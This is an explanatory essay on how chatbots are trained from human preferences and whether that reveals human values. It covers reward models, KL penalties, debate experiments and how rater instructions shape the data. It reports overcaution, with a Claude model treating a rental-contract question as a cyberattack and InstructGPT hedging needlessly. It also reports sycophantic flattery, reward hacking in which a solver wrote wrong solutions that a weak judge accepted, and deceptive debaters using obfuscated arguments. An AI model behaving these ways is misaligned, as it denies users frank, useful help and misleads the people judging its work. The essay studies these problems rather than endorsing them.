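# Can chatbots trained on human preferences reveal human values?

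## How is a chatbot trained on what people prefer?

Feedback training adjusts a chatbot so that it produces replies people like better. Researchers usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare the chatbot's replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will pick, and a training algorithm changes the chatbot until the second model scores its replies highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard pattern in 2022, and developers have been adding to it since.

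The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a language model, partly because people express much of what they value in language.

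### One plan, two replies

A user might paste a plan for a café into a chatbot and ask for feedback. The plan assumes 400 customers a day on a quiet side street, and the user's savings would cover three months' rent. The chatbot could reply frankly that the customer estimate looks far too high and that the money would run out before the café had built up regular customers. Or it could flatter the user by praising the concept and the name, and offer to help with the menu. Researchers call the second behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

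A rater (papers also use "labeler" and "annotator") is a person who compares or scores replies like these. Most raters are paid contractors, so the rater here is probably not the person with savings at stake. Suppose the rater picks the flattering reply. That pick expresses a preference, which is a person's ranking of one option over another at a given moment. A value is what a person holds important over time and across situations, and would stand by on reflection. The same rater might care a great deal about honesty and still pick the flattering reply because it was pleasant to read.

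Developers collect raters' choices between replies, or the scores raters give them, as preference data. In the café example, a record would contain the user's message, the two replies and a mark showing which one the rater preferred. Developers use many thousands of these records to train a reward model, which predicts which reply raters will prefer. The model takes in a message and a reply and outputs a single number, called the reward, which is higher for replies that raters are more likely to prefer.

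### The training steps

Training starts long before any rater sees a reply. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large collection of writing. The pretrained model can continue text fluently, but it doesn't yet act as an assistant. Given the café plan, it might well write another page of the plan. Developers therefore usually add a stage in which the model learns to imitate good replies that people have written as demonstrations.

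*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives several reasons not to train a chatbot on demonstrations alone. Good demonstrations are expensive, qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy, and people find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one.

Next, the developer samples replies. A language model picks each token at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities, so the same message can produce a frank reply on one run and a flattering reply on the next. Raters then choose among the replies. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four replies at a time to get more than one comparison from each reading of the prompt. They had also tried asking for scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful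 on simulated tasks.

Many developers now offer raters a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale but reduced each answer to A or B before training the reward model, which discarded how strongly the rater felt. Lambert also points out that the winning reply only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so it may not be good. For example, a rater who sees two useless replies about the café may still mark one as better.

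Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to describe how OpenAI organises this work today. Hundreds of contractors read messages from real ChatGPT users, summarise what they think each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. They follow labelling instructions, the written guidance on what to reward and penalise. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A contractor with that aim would presumably mark down the flattering café reply, even if they liked it themselves.

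The developer then fits the reward model to these choices. Developers usually start with a copy of the language model and replace its final layer, which predicts tokens, with a new one that outputs a single number. The copy already represents a good deal about language, so it has less to learn from the comparisons.

A reward model is necessary because people are too slow to judge everything a system does in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and receives a reward for each attempt, and Christiano and colleagues noted that this can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Paying a person to judge all of it would cost far too much. In their experiments, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. The share was similarly small in the 2019 language experiments, where the largest runs used 60,000 human labels and about two million generated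 texts.

In the last step, the chatbot writes replies to messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's internal settings to make high-scoring replies more likely. A common choice of algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each adjustment. As the chatbot changes, its replies become less like those the raters judged, and the reward model's predictions become less reliable. Developers therefore ask raters to judge new replies and refit the reward model, sometimes over many rounds.

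### From choices to rewards

Turning picks into numbers requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the reward of reply A and $r(B)$ for the reward of reply B. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718. The right-hand form contains only the difference between the rewards. If the frank and the flattering reply have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better-scoring reply a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one will defeat the other.

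Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate rewards from raters' choices. If 73 raters out of 100 pick the frank reply, a reward gap of about 1 makes that split most likely, so fitting pushes the two rewards towards that gap. It does this for every comparison in the data at once, and because the reward model is a single network, what it learns from replies to one message also affects the rewards it gives replies to others.

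Rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 101.5 and 100.5, because adding a constant to both leaves the difference between them unchanged. Liu and colleagues state formally that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A score of 1.5 for the frank reply therefore has no meaning by itself. Comparisons within single conversations also don't determine how that score should relate to the score of, say, a recipe in another conversation. Developers pick a convention, such as setting the average reward to zero.

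The plain formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide. At a gap of 5, the worse reply should win less than 1% of the time. But people misclick and lose concentration whatever the gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which means that no reply has a predicted chance of winning above 95%.

When raters choose among four replies, the formula needs only more terms in the denominator. Let $x$ be the user's message, $y_0$ to $y_3$ the four replies, and $y_b$ the one that the rater picked. Ziegler and colleagues fitted their reward model by making this quantity as small as possible:

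$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}\right]$$

The fraction is the predicted probability of the rater's pick, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all recorded choices. Statisticians call this expression a negative log-likelihood. The paper leaves out the minus sign, which is needed because the loss is meant to be minimised. If a reward model gives all four replies the same score, the predicted probability of whichever one the rater picks is 25%, and the loss is 1.39. If it scores the picked reply 2 points above each of the others, the probability rises to 71% and the loss falls to 0.34.

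### The penalty for drifting

A chatbot that chased the reward and nothing else would soon find replies that the reward model overrates. The model has seen only a limited range of text, and outside that range its scores can be badly wrong. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a modified reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ under the original pretrained model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the chatbot in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the reply keeps its full reward. If the chatbot has become ten times more likely to produce the reply, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 its reward falls by 0.23. The average of the logarithm over the chatbot's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL)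 divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so researchers usually call the penalty a "KL penalty". Later systems mostly measure the drift from the model after it has been trained on demonstrations.

The penalty keeps the chatbot within the range where the reward model is reliable and preserves some variety in the replies. In the 2019 experiments on writing style, where raters judged only the style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

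The strength of the penalty also determines how far the trained chatbot's behaviour departs from the split among raters. Liu and colleagues give the best possible solution to the penalised problem: each reply's original probability, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose the frank and the flattering reply started out equally likely and the reward for flattery is higher by 1, meaning that 73% of raters picked it. With $\beta$ at 1, the chatbot would flatter the user in 73% of the cases where it gave one of the two replies, matching the raters. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of flattery would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. Real training runs stop short of the best solution, but a weak penalty still pushes the chatbot towards almost always giving the reply most raters preferred, which hides the 27% who preferred frankness.

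Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that adjusts the chatbot directly from the recorded choices. The reward is implicit in the chatbot's own probabilities, but the method still uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same penalty, so it makes the same assumptions about how people choose.

### What else shapes a chatbot in 2026

Human choices are now one of several influences on a chatbot's training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides the training that follows pretraining into imitation of demonstrations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. These checks take few resources and give the same result every time. But *What Broke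 & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness.

For tasks like that, developers increasingly use an AI model as the judge. They also write down what the judge or the chatbot should aim for. Anthropic uses a long document, which it calls a constitution, at various stages of training its Claude models. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies, which human raters provide in the classic method. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says the model should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and should avoid empty validation, which comes close to settling the café case in advance.

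OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, and adds that no single method teaches all of the behaviour in it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. People at the companies draft these principles, so a chatbot's frankness about a business plan may be due as much to the drafters as to any rater.

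Human raters still have plenty of work, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it too uses human review to improve its models. According to Lambert's textbook, it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the newest chatbots comes from people and how much comes from other models.

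## Why might talking with people teach a machine their values?

OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (September 2019) explains why the company moved from video games and simulated robots to the language experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. The company wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which it believed was "key to extracting information about human values".

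The post makes that claim in one sentence. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), a paper published seven months earlier, gives the fuller case. Geoffrey Irving also worked on the language experiments, and Amanda Askell later became the first-named author of Claude's constitution. They proposed asking people a very large number of questions about what they want and using the answers much as feedback training uses raters' choices. The plan works only if people give good answers, which is why Irving and Askell wanted social scientists.

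Irving and Askell roughly define human values as "whatever it is that causes people to choose one option over another" in a given case, "suitably corrected by reflection", and with "differences between groups of people taken into account". The first part is very broad. If a rater picks the flattering reply about the café because it was pleasant to read, that pleasantness counts as a value until the rater rejects it on reflection. So the definition relies mainly on reflection to separate values from other causes of choice. Irving and Askell also mean a person's "full set of detailed preferences" rather than general goals such as happiness or loyalty. A liking for window seats would be included, though many people wouldn't call that a value.

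### The argument in five premises

Put as a list, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human values are too complex to write down as rules.
2. People are better at judging particular cases than at stating the rules behind their judgements.
3. People express their values in language, and language lets a machine ask questions, answer them and give reasons.
4. When people judge a machine's replies, their judgements carry information about their values.
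5. A model trained on those judgements recovers that information and extends it to new cases.

The complexity in premise 1 arises in everyday cases as well as moral dilemmas. In a 2018 talk, Askell gave the example of the principle "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over while shaking their hand breaks this principle, but pushing them out of the path of a car doesn't. Almost everyone agrees about both cases, but a machine following the principle would have to recognise harm and know when it is justified. Irving and Askell add that values are hard to separate from facts. For example, a machine can't follow a rule that mentions gender unless it can recognise gender, and they cite a study of commercial classifiers that made errors on 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women.

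Developers now write values down at length, in documents such as Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They can rely on models having learned from pretraining roughly what people mean by "needlessly", which a programmer in 2019 could not. Premise 1 still holds only to the extent that the wording leaves many cases open. Irving discussed one on a podcast episode, Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024). DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had a rule against pretending to be a doctor. It could still explain what a white blood cell is, because that is biology, but the boundary between biology and medical advice is vague. Irving expected written rules to become enormous, and wanted both raters and machines to apply them.

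Irving and Askell offer premise 2 more as a hope than a finding. If people can't reliably report the reasoning behind their intuitions, perhaps they can still say which of two outcomes is better. Askell said she couldn't tell an AI assistant everything she wanted, but she could tell it that saving her 20 minutes was better than saving her 10. A machine trained on enough judgements like that would have the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that people have.

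Some values, though, only show up across many cases. Irving's example on the podcast was a poem in which the model names a character Susan. The name is fine by itself, but a rater who reads only that poem doesn't know which names the model would choose in a thousand others, so they can't tell whether it treats men and women evenly. For values such as fairness, judging one case at a time may be worse than stating a rule.

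### What language adds

Irving gave the simplest argument for premise 3 in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*: "if we want to do what humans want, we should ask them". People also use language to work out what they ought to want. OpenAI noted in 2019 that training on language allows criteria such as "don't lie", which have no obvious equivalent in an Atari game.

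Language probably helps most by letting people explain their reasons. Askell imagined asking someone whether they would rather eat an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. The choice alone answers only that question. If the machine also learns that people like to eat a certain amount at a meal, it doesn't need to ask about 1,000 pancakes or many similar choices. She acknowledged that a machine could learn the same things from choices alone, but it would need far more of them.

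Ordinary feedback training uses little of this. The machine in the 2019 experiments never asked raters why they had picked one text over the others. OpenAI suggested in the blog post that describing what was wrong with a summary might work better than comparing two summaries. Even when developers also collect written critiques, a standard reward model learns from the choice, so premise 3 supports a richer exchange than usually takes place.

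### From judgements to a model

For a system that produces text, "better" covers both facts and values. Irving and Askell's examples of better statements include "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain". A rater who picks the frank reply about the café may care about honesty, or may know that 400 customers a day is implausible on a side street, but the recorded choice is the same in both cases.

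Irving and Askell accepted that judgements mix facts with values because they doubted that anyone building a model could cleanly separate the two. The mixture does little harm if the aim is a useful chatbot, but it matters much more if someone wants to infer the rater's values from the data. Premise 4 is therefore easy to accept in the modest form that judgements carry some information about values along with much else. In the 2019 summarising experiments, for example, judgements also reflected a preference for summaries that copied whole sentences.

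To support premise 5, Irving and Askell could point to successes in Atari games, simple robotics tasks and small grid-shaped worlds. They also planned to keep asking new questions as the system learned to do new things, which narrows but does not close the gap between old cases and new ones.

Irving has since become openly wary of relying on models to close this gap. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his team had trained Sparrow to be fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered questions politely but also readily wrote horrible racist poems. The interviewer suggested that a more capable model would surely avoid racism in poems too. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but said a recent Claude model had treated a mundane question about his rental contract as a possible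 cyberattack.

Irving recalled sketching this disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving thought the step beyond human ability would be too large for the earlier data to cover.

### Pleasing people and knowing what they value

The five premises can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that a chatbot trained this way behaves in ways people approve of. The strong conclusion is that the chatbot has a model of what people value, or that researchers can extract one from it.

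A waiter could learn which dishes a regular customer sends back, and serve her well for years, without finding out whether she avoids meat for her health, her religion or the sake of animals. He would have learned her preferences but not the values behind them. If the kitchen then added something new, such as lab-grown meat, he would have trouble guessing whether she would eat it.

The 2019 results on writing style are evidence for the weak conclusion. OpenAI trained models to continue a text in a cheerful or descriptive style, using 5,000 comparisons for each. Raters preferred the results to the original model's writing 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The same raters had made the comparisons used in training, and they were judging a style that OpenAI had chosen. Their high approval shows that the training produced the intended style, but it is little evidence of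 what the raters cared about.

OpenAI's phrase about "extracting information" and Irving and Askell's plan to train a model of people's values, then optimise an AI system against it, both point to the strong conclusion. By 2024 Irving had moved some way from this. On Clearer Thinking he said "you don't want to actually have to know what human values are", or at least not in much detail. He preferred to build an assistant that does what its user would endorse, within limits set by other people's judgements. When the host asked about an assistant working for the Unabomber, Irving said it should also have to satisfy other people. He accepted that this still requires some model of human values, but a much less complete one.

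That is a sensible way to make an assistant safer, and it relies less on premises 4 and 5. But it loses much of what made the 2019 claim interesting.

### Why direct answers go wrong

Irving and Askell divided the problem of teaching a machine human values into three parts: finding a satisfactory definition of those values, gathering data that fits the definition, and finding algorithms that learn from the data and generalise. They said they had significant doubts about all three parts of their plan, and they left the algorithms to other papers.

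Their main worry was that people would give bad answers, for four reasons. People have biases, such as favouring their own group. They tend to react quickly to a direct question when careful thought would be better. They also lack specialist knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Finally, some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thinking than anyone can do in the time available.

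The fourth reason is that the right answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. In some communities the right thing may be to return at least half. Irving and Askell suggested that a researcher could discover this by asking earlier players how much someone *should* return, but not by asking how much most people *do* return. Small changes in wording can matter too. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's summary of their paper, mentions research in which people's views of how wrong an action was depended on whether the question included the word "morally".

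Irving and Askell nevertheless held that a right answer exists in such cases. It is the judgement a person would reach if they were shown all their biases, given all the knowledge in the world, and allowed to think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell suggested using it to define alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want.

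They also doubted whether the idea fits real people. It can suggest a perfectly rational self trapped behind a faulty psychology, and they quoted Sugden's objection that human beings aren't built like that. Someone who reflected for a thousand years might reach different conclusions depending on which argument they met first. Irving and Askell expected people and cultures to go on disagreeing even at reflective equilibrium. When they disagree, an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or wait and let people deliberate further.

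Irving later scaled the idea down, saying in 2024 that a system should go "a little ways" towards reflective equilibrium and then stop, because long chains of reasoning are hard to check and likely to go wrong. He also stressed that reflection doesn't mean removing emotion, since a person may think for a while and decide their first intuition was right.

The strong conclusion faces the same difficulty. Irving and Askell define values by what people would choose after reflection, so a researcher checking whether a model has recovered someone's values needs some idea of what that person would choose after reflecting. A record of choices between replies doesn't contain that information. Irving and Askell came close to the same point when they wrote that any alignment scheme is partly a training algorithm and partly a proposed definition of being aligned, since a scheme can't be checked against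 a definition it supplies.

### Debate as a remedy

Their proposed remedy was debate, which Irving and other researchers had introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person reads the transcript and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The researchers hope that honest argument is the best strategy, because a system that lies has to defend claims that a capable opponent can refute.

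Irving and Askell give the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has nothing to add, so Bali wins. In another version, the first objects that Bali is too hot, and the second replies that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first then says that Alaska's summers are pleasant, and the second points out that it is January.

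The judge reads only one exchange, though the debaters could have had many others, about flights, jet lag or cost. If the debaters are good at predicting which arguments will win, a single exchange can stand in for the rest. A system that chose to argue about passports presumably predicted that it would do even worse on the weather. So a short transcript can give the judge some of the benefit of considering every argument.

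Debate is meant to bring out reasons that direct questions miss. In Askell's version, two systems argue about which bicycle she should buy, and one points out that the more expensive bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If she would gladly pay an extra $100 for that, her answer settles the debate and also shows something she cares about. The holiday example shows this less clearly, because Irving and Askell stipulate that the assistant already knows people's values, so the debate only has to apply that knowledge to a decision.

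Debate can also make matters worse. Irving and Askell describe it as an amplifier. A judge who dislikes being biased, and changes their mind when someone points out a bias, will reach better verdicts than they could alone. But a judge who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed will reward the debater who confirms them, and training will reinforce that behavior. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they call this an intuition and don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

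Even a well-meaning judge can go wrong by misunderstanding the question. Irving and Askell ran an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the judge, a layperson sitting in the room, misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater never noticed the mistake. The researchers let a judge ask questions in the next debate, and by 2022 Irving thought it was obvious that the human judge needs to talk too.

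One objection is that debate trains machines to manipulate people. Irving replied in 2024 that ordinary feedback training already does this whenever an emotional trick earns a high score, and that debate at least provides an opponent who can object. That is a fair reply if the opponent can explain the trick and the judge cares, but an opponent doesn't help much against a bias that the judge is content to have. Irving has raised a related problem with debate, which he describes as a shortcut through a much larger process in which people would check every branch of an argument. In an online comment, he noted that if people are systematically biased, even the full process may give unsafe answers, and he called this "a big issue".

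### How debate has fared

In 2019 machines couldn't yet hold a proper debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and the judge. Beth Barnes ran such experiments at OpenAI, in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, dishonest debaters found they could win by using ambiguous language. Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to stop them.

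Dishonest debaters then found a tactic that was harder to counter. They gave a long, complicated argument with an error that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that the argument seemed muddled, and the liar could ask exactly where the flaw was. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. A forecast for the café with forty linked assumptions might hide an error in the same way. Theorists have since described a form of debate that avoids the problem under certain conditions, but according to the agenda, nobody had tested it with people. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

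The best recent evidence on human judges is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began, by design, with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, with three short turns each.

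Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers also tested a stand-in for ordinary feedback training, in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. Accuracy there showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped judges correct themselves, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling judges' votes and weighting them by confidence brought accuracy to 65.3%.

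Results were mixed when weaker AI models did the judging. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, another 2026 paper, offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

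These experiments used debate to help a judge but didn't train the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added that training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is training on feedback from an AI model instead of a human rater. Their model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Without debate, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. When the same model also played a critic who attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

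The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques to get this result. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. This is the amplification that Irving and Askell had feared, although the weak judge here was a machine. A 150-word limit fixed this but left less room for explanation. Resolution, the research organisation Irving co-founded in 2026, makes the general point that debate is useless if honest play is the best strategy in theory but training never reaches it in practice.

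Nearly all of this research uses questions with known answers, such as whether supersonic airliners existed. Irving and Askell had recommended starting there, since researchers can't measure success without knowing the truth. They expected questions about values to be harder, and no answer key can settle whether someone should risk their savings on a café. One of the few experiments on subjective questions is reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). The judges were AI models playing people with opposing views, so the experiment couldn't test whether debate brings a real person closer to what they would endorse on reflection.

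## How much of the feedback comes from the instructions and the job?

Premise 4 was that people's judgements of a machine's replies carry information about their values. The experiments behind OpenAI's 2019 claim cast doubt on this. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each type of text, they used 60,000 choices in which a rater picked the best of four summaries. The model mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

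When the researchers compared the model's summaries with ones written by people, a majority of three raters preferred the model's for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The researchers, however, thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better, and concluded that raters had been judging something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn.

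### Why raters chose copies

The labelling instructions are one explanation. The researchers told raters that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information missing from the source. They didn't tell raters to penalise copying, and a copied sentence is usually true to its source. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or joining sentences that didn't belong together. A rater who followed the instructions carefully would therefore often have had good reason to pick the copy.

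But the human-written summaries were also accurate, according to the researchers, and they still lost. The second explanation is that raters wanted to work quickly. Checking whether a summary copies its source is very easy, and OpenAI described the resulting shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". Raters even preferred summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the source, choosing them over the human-written ones 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They also narrowly preferred them to the trained model's summaries.

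The agreement figures fit this explanation loosely. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater only 38%, where guessing would give 25%. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the researcher–rater figure, but its appendix assigns it to pairs of raters.) So raters agreed with each other somewhat more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a standard of their own. But when the task was choosing cheerful text, raters agreed with each other 38% of the time and with researchers 44%. The margins of error are up to five points, so neither gap is strong evidence.

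A rater might have chosen a copy to save time, because the instructions stressed accuracy, or because they liked the original wording. The record would be the same in all three cases, but only the last choice would reflect the rater's own taste in summaries.

### An instruction in reverse

An accident during the same project shows how strongly an instruction can shape a reward model. For the cheerful-writing task, the researchers asked raters to choose the most positive and happy continuation of a text. They also told raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative and not to choose it, even if it was cheerful.

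A bug then flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text the reward model scored lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting, so the model still wrote natural language. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even from innocent openings. The researchers didn't notice until training had finished, because they were asleep while it ran.

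The model ended up with explicit text rather than sad text, which would seem to be the opposite of happy writing. This suggests that the reward model had given explicit text its lowest scores, most likely because of the instruction. Some raters may well have disliked explicit text anyway, but they had no way to show how much, since the researchers had already told them what to do with it.

### Paying and training the raters

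OpenAI tried again the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) defined the task as producing summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves.

OpenAI's researchers changed the job as well as the instructions. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, not by the number of summaries they judged. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing the guidance. During paid training, new raters sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, right after making their own choice. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held video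 calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

They also made raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post. This slowed each judgement down and exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would have missed.

The new instructions listed six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers asked raters to give more weight to those near the top, but gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. They told raters they would learn this "through practice and feedback on our website". For news articles, they asked raters to care less about smooth sentences, because the human-written summaries had started out as bullet points. So what counted as a good summary depended partly on which set of texts a rater was judging.

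Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after the researchers corrected for length. The correction was needed because raters tended to favour longer summaries and the model had learned to use all the space allowed.

Agreement also improved, although the raw figures are hard to compare because raters now chose between two summaries instead of four. A simple adjustment for guessing is $(a - g)/(1 - g)$, where $a$ is the observed agreement and $g$ is the agreement expected from guessing. The result is 0% when agreement is no better than guessing and 100% when it is perfect.

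| Who is compared, on Reddit posts | 2019, best of four | Adjusted | 2020, better of two | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Two raters | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |
| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |

How often raters agreed with the researchers changed a lot, while the researchers agreed with each other about as much as before. The 77% comes from a subset of the data. Across the whole training set the figure was nearer 73%, but even that adjusts to 46%.

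This improved the data, at least as a guide to summaries. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who couldn't read the post, and most readers presumably want that. On Reddit, simple copying now scored poorly. On news, the new raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand, so the 2019 raters may have been partly right about news.

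But the data may have become less informative about the raters' own values. A rater who cared more about wit than coverage would have had to set that preference aside or risk losing the work. OpenAI acknowledged that its procedure was "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be". It added that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour.

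The 2020 project gives some support to premise 2, that people are better at judging cases than stating rules. The researchers couldn't write down how to weigh accuracy against concision, but they conveyed it to 80 people through examples and corrections, and the reward model learned it from those people's choices. However, the judgement it learned was largely the researchers' own.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

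Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their raters and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

In their fuller account, they name four groups. The raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers shaped the raters' choices by writing the instructions and settling difficult cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the requests, so what they found useful determined which situations the data covered. Some of these requests also reflected what the fourth group, the customers' own users, wanted. A customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for longer,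 which those people may not want. The customers also weren't representative of the public, since OpenAI had taken most of them from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

The researchers chose raters partly for their sensitivity to harmful content and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. They used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, according to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Once hired, the raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

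Coyne distinguishes three reasons for a developer to use raters' judgements. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer has time for, and the developer can overrule them when they get it wrong. Under "evidence", raters supply information the developer lacks, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", a representative group of people has some right to decide how the system behaves. Coyne classes the work of Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang as extension. The 2019 claim about extracting information on human values depends on something closer to evidence, because a developer can't learn much about raters it has selected and trained to answer as it would.

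Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT's hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. For example, when a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors that might matter before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this explanation by removing the instruction. If they were right, someone studying the model could easily conclude that people like cautious answers, when the raters were following instructions.

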